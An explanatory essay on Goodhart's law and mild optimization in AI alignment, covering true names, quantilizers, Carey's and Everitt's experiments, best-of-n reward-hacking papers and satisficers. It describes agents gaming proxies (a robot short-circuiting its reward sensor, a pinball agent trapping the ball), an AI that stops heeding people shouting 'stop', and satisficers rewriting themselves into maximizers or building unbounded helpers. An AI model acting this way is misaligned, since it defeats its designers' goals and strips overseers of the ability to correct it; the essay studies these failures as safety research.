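The example also differs from alignment because it involves a hostile adversary. Another commenter argued that we aim to build AI systems that are on our side, which would help keep the plan on course instead of exploiting every tiny flaw. I think this helps with flaws in the hardware, which a system with the right goal has no reason to exploit, but not with flaws in the goal itself, which the system would be optimizing directly.

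Mutual information can also overstate a leak, which is a safer error for a security engineer than understating one. In RSA, the type of encryption in Genkin's sound attack, anyone can look up the public key, and the public key determines the private one. The mutual information between them is therefore as high as possible, but RSA is still useful because nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. Zero mutual information is the right condition for secrecy against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but it is stricter than necessary against real adversaries.

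### How to recognize a true name

Wentworth's essay originally called true names "precise" formulations. Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, objected that precision is in one sense the opposite of generality, and true names are very general, so Wentworth changed the word to "robust". But Garrabrant didn't think robustness was the defining feature either. He argued that a true name will hold up under optimization because it is a true name, much as an object is hard to push because it has inertia. Wentworth basically agreed, though he thought robustness might still be a sufficient condition.

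A candidate target can pass every test and still fail under stronger optimization than the testers could apply, so researchers need some evidence besides test results that they have the right formulation.

Wentworth suggests looking for formulations that recur. If a concept has a true name, people who study many different instances of it should arrive at the same mathematics each time. He thinks this makes true names in some sense the easiest things to find, although he says few people have the skill. The real test is then to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation has the other properties people expect of the concept.

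Those properties usually involve other concepts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of Isaac Newton trying to work out force, mass and acceleration in the 1660s. Newton couldn't define force on its own. The sign that he had all three right was that they fitted into a simple law, F = ma. A spring's extension also measures force, but nobody would have had much reason to trust that measurement in new situations without a law connecting it to everything else.

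Mutual information does well on these criteria. It is zero exactly when two variables are independent, processing never increases it, and the information from several signals adds up in the way the XOR example shows. Correlation does badly. It can change when the secret's values are relabeled, which shouldn't affect a measure of leakage. Suppose the engineers in the first example relabel the secret's three values from −1, 0 and 1 to 1, 0 and 2. The eavesdropper learns just as much, and the mutual information is still 0.92 bits, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.87.

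Wentworth also gives an example of a wrong formulation, from research on modularity in neural networks, meaning how far a network divides into separate parts. Researchers usually treat the network as a graph and measure how its connections cluster. He considers this hacky but fine for spotting very modular networks. He expects the definition to miss some modular systems and to include some that aren't modular in any important way. Theorems about such a definition tend to need restrictive assumptions and have weak conclusions. He suspects the right definition will involve the flow of information between subsystems, which nobody yet has a nice way to quantify.

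### What alignment would need to name

The most direct solution to the problem of labels that record only what looks good would be the true name of human values, if they have one. Wentworth also suggests a pointer to human values, meaning something a system could use to generate the right target automatically. His example is the nail market, which produces good nails although nobody has written down what makes a nail valuable. Economists now have a mathematical account of when this works. Other substitutes would be the true name of "do what I mean" or of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

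He wants the true names of optimizers and goals to address the problem of systems that learn a different goal from the one they were trained on. With those, researchers could inspect a trained system directly to find out whether it contains an optimizer with a goal they didn't intend. They might also apply the same methods to people to construct a pointer to human values.

These concepts depend on others, and Wentworth's list also includes world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness (the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts on). He explained the connection to a puzzled reader by imagining a researcher trying to write a program about two people who both want an apple. To define "want", the researcher might use a utility function. The inputs to a utility function are variables in a person's model of the world, so the researcher must then define a world model. The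 two people want an actual apple, not just a certain pattern in their senses, so the researcher must also explain what makes a variable in someone's head correspond to an apple on a table.

With a pointer, the designer wouldn't have to write down human values, but the pointer itself would have to survive optimization. One of the essay's readers doubted that any simple rule would work and considered two obvious candidates. A system could satisfy a person's current preferences, but those contradict each other and sometimes involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Or it could aim for whatever the person will approve of afterwards, but brainwashing the person may be the easiest way to get that approval.

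### Telling the agent about Goodhart's law

A designer could build an agent that knows its target is flawed, instead of perfecting the target in advance. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* examines how much that knowledge would help if the agent knew nothing else about the flaw.

Uncertainty about the target is not enough by itself to change what an agent does. The true value can be written as V = U + W, where U is the proxy and W is its error. The agent knows U and has a probability distribution over the possible W. If this distribution is symmetric, so that any W is as likely as −W, the possible errors cancel and the expected true value of any policy is its proxy score. The agent then maximizes U just as it would if it had no doubts.

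Armstrong illustrates this with another nail factory, where U counts straight pieces of metal and V counts real nails. Reversing the sign of the error turns V into 2U − V, which is twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of nails. An agent with symmetric uncertainty assigns equal probability to its designers wanting that and wanting nails.

No human would make this mistake, but algebra alone can't rule it out. One participant in the discussion of *The reverse Goodhart problem* pointed out that each of the two functions can be defined in terms of the other in the same way, so neither has a special status. Somebody has to tell the agent that people want something like V, because that is a fact about people.

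Armstrong's proposal is to tell the agent that maximizing the proxy would turn out worse than some default policy. Call the default policy π₀ and the proxy-maximizing policy π*. Since V = U + W, the statement that V is higher under π₀ than under π* can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi_0] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi^*] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^*] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] \;\ge\; 0$$

The right-hand difference can't be negative, because no policy has a higher U than π*. If some error W satisfies this condition, then −W doesn't, so the errors no longer cancel. The agent now maximizes U plus the average of the errors that remain possible, which can be very different from maximizing U. The condition also becomes more restrictive for more capable agents, since they can raise U further above its default level.

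How much this helps depends on what else the agent believes about the errors. Suppose it has three policies to choose from, and for each of the two ambitious ones the error is either +15 or −15, with equal probability:

| Policy | Proxy (U) | Possible true value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly maximize | 9 | 24 or −6 |
| Maximize | 10 | 25 or −5 |

With no further information, the agent maximizes, expecting a V of 10. Once it learns that maximizing is worse than the default, it knows maximizing has a V of −5. If it thinks the errors of the two ambitious policies are independent, nearly maximizing still has an expected V of 9, so it does that instead. If it knows the two policies share an error, it sticks with the default.

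One of Armstrong's readers made essentially the same objection, that without some structure in W, the agent will find a different policy that scores almost as high on the proxy and fails in some other way. Another reader considered a proxy that omits one of two features competing for the same resources, like the proxies Neth studies. Even an agent that knows it is missing exactly one feature can't tell when to stop, because that depends on how scarce the resources are and how much the missing feature matters. Armstrong himself says that knowing about Goodhart's law isn't enough to find a good V, and that the agent will need other information.

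### What remains when the uncertainty is gone

The obvious next step is to let the agent gather that information. Its designers could tell it to treat U as an estimate of something it doesn't fully know, and to improve the estimate as it learns. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that this fixes only part of the problem. He introduces a third quantity, T, the formal target that the designers tell the system to learn. U is then the system's current estimate of T, and V is still what the designers actually want. The total error has two parts:

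$$U - V = (U - T) + (T - V)$$

As the system learns more, U approaches T and the first part shrinks. But learning about T doesn't reduce the second part, which comes from the designers' mistakes in defining T. Strong optimization will find those mistakes as it would any others.

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is very unsure about T. What people do and say is evidence about their brains, so the AI pays attention when somebody warns it that killing the cat is bad. Later it can scan a brain completely, and it discovers that T, as the designers defined it, is highest when it gives people heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want". People shout at it to stop, but this no longer has any effect because the AI already knows everything about brains that T depends on.

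The AI hasn't made an error in reasoning here. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability that has already reached one. The definition was wrong about some actions from the start, but the AI's early uncertainty happened to keep it from taking them. Learning more removed that protection and made the AI more dangerous.

An AI that is uncertain about values may still fail to avoid actions that might be terrible, though some people hope the uncertainty will make it cautious. Yudkowsky points out that this approach uses the AI's uncertainty about T as a proxy for how far its estimate is from V. Optimization can break this proxy too. The AI may underestimate its uncertainty about some actions, which makes them look better than they should. It may also be rightly certain about T in a region where T itself is wrong. Yudkowsky expects this second failure to become more common as AI systems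 get smarter.

If the uncertainty is permanent, so that nothing the AI observes could ever settle what T is, the AI may be unable to get strong evidence about T at all, and people shouting "stop" would again have no effect. The designers could instead give it a range of possible values broad enough to include something close to V, and make it avoid anything that might be terrible according to any of them. But almost every action is terrible according to some possible set of values, so an AI that cautious might never do anything. Yudkowsky expects that frustrated programmers would then switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and that optimization would lead the AI to cases they had wrongly judged safe.

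This argument about what could go wrong is strongest when T is badly wrong somewhere. If T were close to V on every option, the 2e bound would apply and a fully informed AI would do little harm by maximizing T. T is a pointer in Wentworth's sense, a rule for getting from facts about people to a target. An uncertain agent can learn the details of human values later, but its designers still have to get that rule right before it starts.

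## How does a quantilizer limit optimization, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust and shifts it towards higher scores, without letting any action become much more likely than it was. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, described the design in *Quantilizers* (2016).

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ over actions, a proxy U and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by their expected U and works down from the top until it has covered a share q of the base probability. Then it picks one of the covered actions at random, choosing each action a with probability γ(a)/q. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its base probability above the cutoff counts, as with output A in the top half of Gans's example. If several actions tie at the cutoff, Taylor's definition orders them arbitrarily, while *On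 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ.

At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution contains.

A system can approximate a quantilizer without listing every possible action. For q = 0.01, it can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them with U, and choose one of the top ten at random. This method needs more draws as q shrinks, so a one-in-a-billion quantilizer would need billions of draws.

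### The cost bound

Let c(a) be any harm that U leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. No action has more than 1/q times its base probability, so if Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

According to MIRI's summary of the paper, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much.

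Suppose that one in 100,000 actions in the base distribution causes a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most 1 time in 1,000. The rate is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1% by U. If disasters are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000, and if none rank in the top 1%, it is zero. Each extra bit of selection halves q and doubles the bound, which reaches 100% at q = 0.00001. A maximizer has no such bound, however rare disasters are in the base distribution, because it always chooses the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous.

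The designer doesn't need to know what c is, or even to have thought of it. The same inequality applies to every harm that the base distribution rarely causes.

The same bound holds when the system draws a finite sample. If it draws 1,000 actions and picks randomly from the top ten, each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being used. The probability of choosing a particular action a is therefore at most 1,000 × γ(a) × 1/10, or 100 times its base probability. By the same reasoning, best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer have the same worst case, but the quantilizer gets a slightly higher proxy score on average. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-100 averages 0.990 and the quantilizer averages 0.995.

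### Why no other rule does better

Suppose a designer requires that the agent's expected harm be at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution γ, whatever the harm turns out to be. If only one action a is harmful, the agent must choose a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Any action could be the harmful one, so the requirement amounts to capping the probability of each action at 1/q times its probability under γ.

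A quantilizer gets the most U possible under those caps by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

*Mild optimization*, an article on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, presents the same result as a game. An adversary may make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but there is a limit on the expected harm it can add to the default course of events. It can make an outcome terrible and stay within that limit if the outcome is very improbable by default. An agent that aims only for one such outcome will therefore lose, and its best response is to spread probability over a range of good outcomes.

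This optimality depends on the designer not knowing which actions are safe. A designer who knows that certain actions are harmless can lift the caps on those actions and get more U at no extra risk, and one who knows which actions are dangerous can exclude them.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The bound is relative to the starting distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. MIRI's summary suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. If a system has to cure cancer, for example, people would almost never try to reduce cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal illness. That plan would start with a tiny probability, and the quantilizer could raise it by at most a factor of 1/q, even if the plan scored very highly on U. The same cap applies to the plan of handing the job to a maximizer, though Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has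 no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

Nobody has the true distribution of human actions, so in practice the designer would train a model on examples of what people do. A language model trained to predict human text, before any reinforcement learning, is an obvious candidate. But quantilizing magnifies the model's mistakes by the same factor as everything else. Suppose the model gives 0.1% of its probability to actions no person would take, an error rate that would look excellent in most tests on ordinary examples. If the proxy ranks those actions highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose them 10% of the time. The humans' disaster rate of 1 in 100,000 then hardly matters, because the model's errors are a hundred times as common.

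### Many small choices

An agent that acts repeatedly can quantilize each choice separately or quantilize a whole plan. Suppose it takes ten steps and uses q = 0.5 for each. Each step can be up to twice as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence of ten can be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If the agent instead ranked whole ten-step plans and sampled from the top half, no plan could become more than twice as likely.

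The difference appears even with two steps. Suppose the agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 at each step, the proxy is the sum of the two numbers, and the base distribution picks both uniformly at random.

| Method | Average proxy score | Worst-case rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1 |
| Top eighth of pairs | 1.67 | 8 |
| Top eighth at each step | 1.88 | 64 |
| Top 1/64 of pairs | 1.88 | 64 |

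Quantilizing each step separately scores higher than taking the top eighth of pairs, but only because it selects harder overall. At the same level of risk, choosing among pairs scores slightly higher (1.882 against 1.875).

The multiplied bound is the worst case, and it applies when harm comes from a combination of steps. If each step does its own harm and the harms simply add up, ten separate steps at q = 0.5 at most double the total harm.

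However, assuming that harms add up can be a serious mistake. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that does each half the time. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Whatever the system decides, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. But together the trades could encode any program, including a dangerous AI. This is more a counterexample to the assumption that harms add up than a forecast, because a system that quantilized each trade for profit would have no reason to write such a program. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

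Agents in a Markov decision process can take a middle course if harm depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state. The designer can then penalize the largest ratio between the agent's time in a state and the base policy's time there. Linear programming finds the best policy under that penalty in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The designer still has to be right that harm doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the states.

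### When success is as rare as disaster

The cap applies to good outcomes too. If a researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure in a day's work, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that researcher has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. *Mild optimization* cites this as a reason to think quantilizing isn't exactly what designers want. When good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer will tend not to achieve them.

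Suppose the base distribution succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d. To make success likely, q has to be roughly as small as s, which means the chance of a disaster can reach about d/s. If people succeed 1 time in 1,000 and cause a disaster 1 time in 100,000, a quantilizer can make success likely while keeping the disaster risk to about 1%. For the one-in-a-billion cure, with the same disaster rate, the bound gives no protection once q is small enough to make success likely. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks that people already succeed at occasionally, where the aim is to succeed reliably.

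### A few bits of output

A quantilizer is also roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Some people see this as a reason to give up on quantilizers, because alignment researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and mostly found that unsatisfactory.

If the base distribution gives every n-bit program a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor, then a quantilizer with q equal to that minimum probability does at least as well as the best strategy an n-bit program can describe. Conversely, an optimizer limited to programs of about n bits does about as well as the quantilizer. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a fixed list of samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2ⁿ will fall in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, so the first such sample should appear within a few times 2ⁿ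 places. The optimizer can specify it by its position, which takes about n bits plus a constant for the instructions.

Both halves compare scores on U, but the case for quantilizers concerns costs that U omits. The constant also matters much more for those costs, because an extra 20 bits adds little to the length of a computer program but multiplies the cost bound by about a million. The first half also needs a base distribution that gives every short program a fair share of probability, which a distribution of human actions doesn't do. A dangerous program may be short even though almost no person would ever write it.

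The equivalence undermines a careless version of the proposal in which the base distribution is all possible programs, weighted by how short they are. That quantilizer is no safer than an optimizer with a narrow output channel. With q = 0.01, the agent makes a 6.6-bit choice. This seems fairly safe if it's choosing among a hundred things a sensible person might have done, but the safety comes from those options rather than from the small number of bits.

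### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, true value is V = U + I, where I is a reward the agent never sees. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, across which I is known to average at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will get them mostly right when demonstrating the task.

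Carey asks which strategy has the highest guaranteed V, which is the V it achieves when I is as unfavourable as the demonstrations allow. The best strategy depends on the limits of I.

| Hidden reward I | Best strategy | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | Quantilize | Average U of the top fraction, minus k/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximize or imitate | The larger of (highest U − c) and (average U of the demonstrations − k) |
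| No limit either way | Imitate | Average U of the demonstrations, minus k |

The first row is Taylor's setting. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the demonstrations and k is 0.005, imitation guarantees 0.495. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average U of 0.95 and loses at most 0.05 to hidden costs, so it guarantees 0.90. With q = 0.01, the possible loss rises to 0.5 and the guarantee falls back to 0.495, so the best q depends on how large the hidden costs can be.

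Many algorithms that combine imitation with optimization have no guarantee in this setting. An algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to the demonstrations usually settles on one action. If the actions form a continuum, each has zero probability under the base distribution, so the chosen action could do unlimited harm without that harm showing up in the demonstrations.

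The second row might describe a system that suggests drug candidates for a laboratory to test. A bad candidate wastes one test, while the value of a good one could be almost unlimited. In the worst case for a quantilizer, everything in its top fraction has the full hidden loss of c, while large hidden benefits elsewhere keep the demonstrations' average up. A maximizer can't lose more than c either, so it may as well choose the option with the highest U.

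In the third row, hidden benefits can mask hidden costs. Suppose 1% of the demonstrated actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and another 1% have −1,000. The two cancel, so the demonstrations look perfect and k is zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep all the bad actions and none of the good ones, and so average −100. Larger hidden values can make that average arbitrarily bad. MIRI's summary mentions a similar weakness from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Such extremes may well be normal for actions with long-run consequences.

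Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to allow hidden benefits of up to some positive c, which lowers the guarantee by a further c(1 − q)/q. In the example with U between 0 and 1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.01 lowers the guarantee by 0.09 at q = 0.1 and by 0.99 at q = 0.01. The case for a small q therefore requires the proxy to miss almost nothing good, which is a strong assumption when the proxy's other omissions are the reason for quantilizing.

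### Carey's experiments

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, adapted from a standard set of reinforcement-learning environments so that the agent's reward differed from the real aim.

In Mountain Car, the goal was for a car starting in a valley to reach the finish line as fast as possible, and the proxy was how far right the car was at each moment. In Hopper, the goal was for a simulated robot to move forward and stay up, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward on average. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between the upper-right bumpers.

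The human demonstrations came from 901 games of Mountain Car, about 3,800 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it would bounce indefinitely. All three got low true scores despite their high proxy scores, and the quantilizers got better true scores in each task.

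The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. These results don't fully support the statement in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

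The results also don't follow the theory. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but it had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden reward couldn't be positive. One likely reason is that Video Pinball had less data. The top hundredth of its 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper, and a network can't learn much from four games. Carey points out that the guarantees apply to exact sampling from a known base distribution, whereas these networks only approximated it from a limited number of examples.

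### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

No agent can do well without some assumption about which readings can be wrong. The robot could distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading could be the faulty one. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that high rewards are common (at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ), and that the agent can stay in any state it likes. Even then, ordinary reinforcement learners can miss nearly all the true reward available, and so can agents that treat the signal only as evidence about the true reward.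 Both may settle on a state with a very high but false reading.

Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify. At worst, m of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

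This is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward.

This version's base distribution gives every state an equal chance, and it needs no human behaviour to start from. The choice of distribution matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that occasionally acts at random, as many reinforcement learners do, will mostly end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks randomly between the two states reaches the good one half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies has the same flaw as sampling from actions, because many policies can get their reward from the same faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent, which has to look for policies that get their rewards from separate states. They describe it as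 a theoretical construction that needs too much data and computation to use.

They also tested the simpler idea on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run. The baselines were Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The figures are average true rewards.

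| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. An ideal quantilizer that chose evenly among the tiles above its threshold would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, and most of the results are close to that. But with a single goal tile, the results range from 0.05 to 0.38, even though all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so should select the same tiles. This variation presumably comes from how the agents learned, since the rule itself doesn't produce it.

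Results also varied a lot between runs, which the averages don't show. With two goal tiles, the standard deviations were above 0.4, because a run that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing. That much variation wouldn't be acceptable for a decision that people can make only once, though it may be for a robot on a grid.

### Recent tests of related methods

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have nevertheless tested or analysed similar methods, mostly versions of best-of-n that don't always pick the top-scoring output. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward must either keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. For cases where it rises and then falls, the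 paper proposes hedging, which balances the proxy against staying close to the original distribution.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a randomized best-of-n designed to protect private training data. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the average error in favour of the chosen response grows without limit as ordinary best-of-n draws more samples. Under the randomized version, it levels off at the error variance divided by the scale of the added noise. This protection is narrower than a quantilizer's because it depends on how the errors are distributed and limits only their average.

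In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026), the system discards outputs that fail an imperfect safety check, then selects for reward among the rest. A pessimism setting controls how cautiously it selects. With 8,192 samples, the system chose unsafe outputs 15.2% of the time at the weakest setting reported, 4.2% at a stronger one and 1.5% at the strongest. True reward was highest at or near the strongest setting. When the unsafe outputs no longer had the heavier-tailed errors, plain selection stopped choosing them by 32 samples. This fits the earlier result that hard selection is dangerous mainly when errors are heavy-tailed.

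A test on robots found smaller gains. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidate actions with sampling from them at random, with a preference for high scores. Without any selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. With under-responsive dynamics, taking the highest score raised this to 48.7%, and sampling raised it to 53.0% while cutting safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement was similar with over-responsive dynamics. With noisy outputs, sampling gained only about one percentage point over taking the highest score. The best strength of preference for high scores differed in each condition, and a very weak preference lost most of the benefit.

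## Do satisficers and other bounded agents stay bounded?

A quantilizer stays mild by staying close to a base distribution that its designers trust. Another approach, which needs no such distribution, is to give the agent a goal it can finish or a standard it can meet. This is meant to leave the agent no reason to keep optimizing, but limiting the goal does not limit the effort the agent spends on it.

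### Painting one car pink

LessWrong's *Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with a powerful AI that is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, without filling the galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve its score at the twentieth decimal place.

Capping the utility function is an obvious way to try to get this behaviour, but it leaves the AI maximizing the probability of success. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add no utility in themselves, but the AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it can always increase its expected utility by making success more likely. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, however many more resources it uses.

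Suppose the paint on each car has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. One car gives a success probability of 0.999, two give 0.999999, and three give 0.999999999. Each gain is about a thousandth of the one before, but no gain is ever zero, so the AI always has a reason to paint another car. If every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses slightly more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can reach.

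### A threshold permits extreme plans

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, the AI may buy a can of paint, paint a car pink, and stop there. But a plan that uses up a galaxy to raise that chance to 0.99999999 also passes, so the threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans.

A threshold on expected utility can also allow gambles that a cap on utility would rule out. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gave an example with paperclips. An agent wants an expected total of at least 9, and it can take a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance at 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected total is 10, so the gamble meets the threshold, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the agent instead maximized a utility that stopped rising at 9 paperclips, the gamble would be nearly worthless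 and the agent would make 9.

Another reader pointed out that the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how it chooses among several options that pass its threshold. Its safety depends almost entirely on that rule. In Gans's example of three outputs, a proxy threshold of 0.6 admits both A, which is good, and C, which is the worst of the three. A satisficer that picks between them with equal probability gets an expected true value of 0.65. One that picks in proportion to their base probabilities chooses C only 4% of the time and gets 0.88, but picking this way is the main idea of a quantilizer.

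### Why a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer

Even a satisficer with a sensible way of choosing among ordinary plans may not remain a satisficer. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to build an agent of another kind or replace itself with one. *Mild optimization* distinguishes this from reflective consistency, which only requires that the agent approve of its present way of choosing. A satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because either another satisficer or a maximizer can meet its threshold.

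Armstrong's argument begins with a comparison between two agents that differ only in how they choose:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So if a satisficer has any strategy that reaches its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and choosing its later actions that way. For an agent that can easily edit its own code, this may be simpler than working out a complicated strategy. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would punish it for being a maximizer.

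The inequality concerns the score U, not what the designers want. If U is a flawed proxy, the satisficer's lower score may have kept it safe.

One reader objected that a satisficer has no reason to rewrite itself if its prospects are already good enough. Armstrong's argument does imply that such an agent is indifferent between rewriting itself and staying the same. But another reader, BruceyB, found a case where the only good enough option is for the satisficer to rewrite itself.

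Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because they meet her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target in expectation only by rewriting herself before the toss.

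Sally is under pressure to rewrite herself as a maximizer because her target equals the best result available. If her target were 8.5, she could stay as she was, though becoming a maximizer would still be acceptable. She could also avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. In this game she would then act as a maximizer does, but in a game where several strategies met her target, she could still choose among them in her usual way.

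Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again has a flaw, which a commenter found after trying to design such an agent. Once the agent reaches the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off, and then no bad news can lower its estimate.

Much of the disagreement under Armstrong's post was about definitions. One critic wanted to build satisfaction into the utility function, so that 9 paperclips and 10 would be worth the same and Sally would gain nothing by switching. The reply was that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Both sides eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximizers or tend to become them, depending on the definition. In the pink car example, the agent therefore either always pushes for more certainty or might start doing so.

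### Optimizers in the environment

Preventing an agent from editing its own code doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can build a maximizer somewhere else. One of Armstrong's readers considered this the more realistic danger. An agent might satisfy its goal by building a helper that gathers resources, and the helper could keep gathering them after the agent had stopped.

It is hard to say when an agent has built another optimizer. A thermostat pushes a room towards a particular temperature, so even installing one adds some optimization to the world. The agent can also take the highest-ranked solution as easily as a random good one at many steps in its own reasoning. According to *Mild optimization*, designers could rely on a satisficer to stay mild only if it ran entirely on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

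Quantilizers do somewhat better. The article describes them as possible progress towards a reflectively stable design and says that a quantilizer is less prone than a satisficer to becoming a maximizer. But it doesn't prove that quantilizers are stable, and it still treats stability as the main unsolved part of mild optimization.

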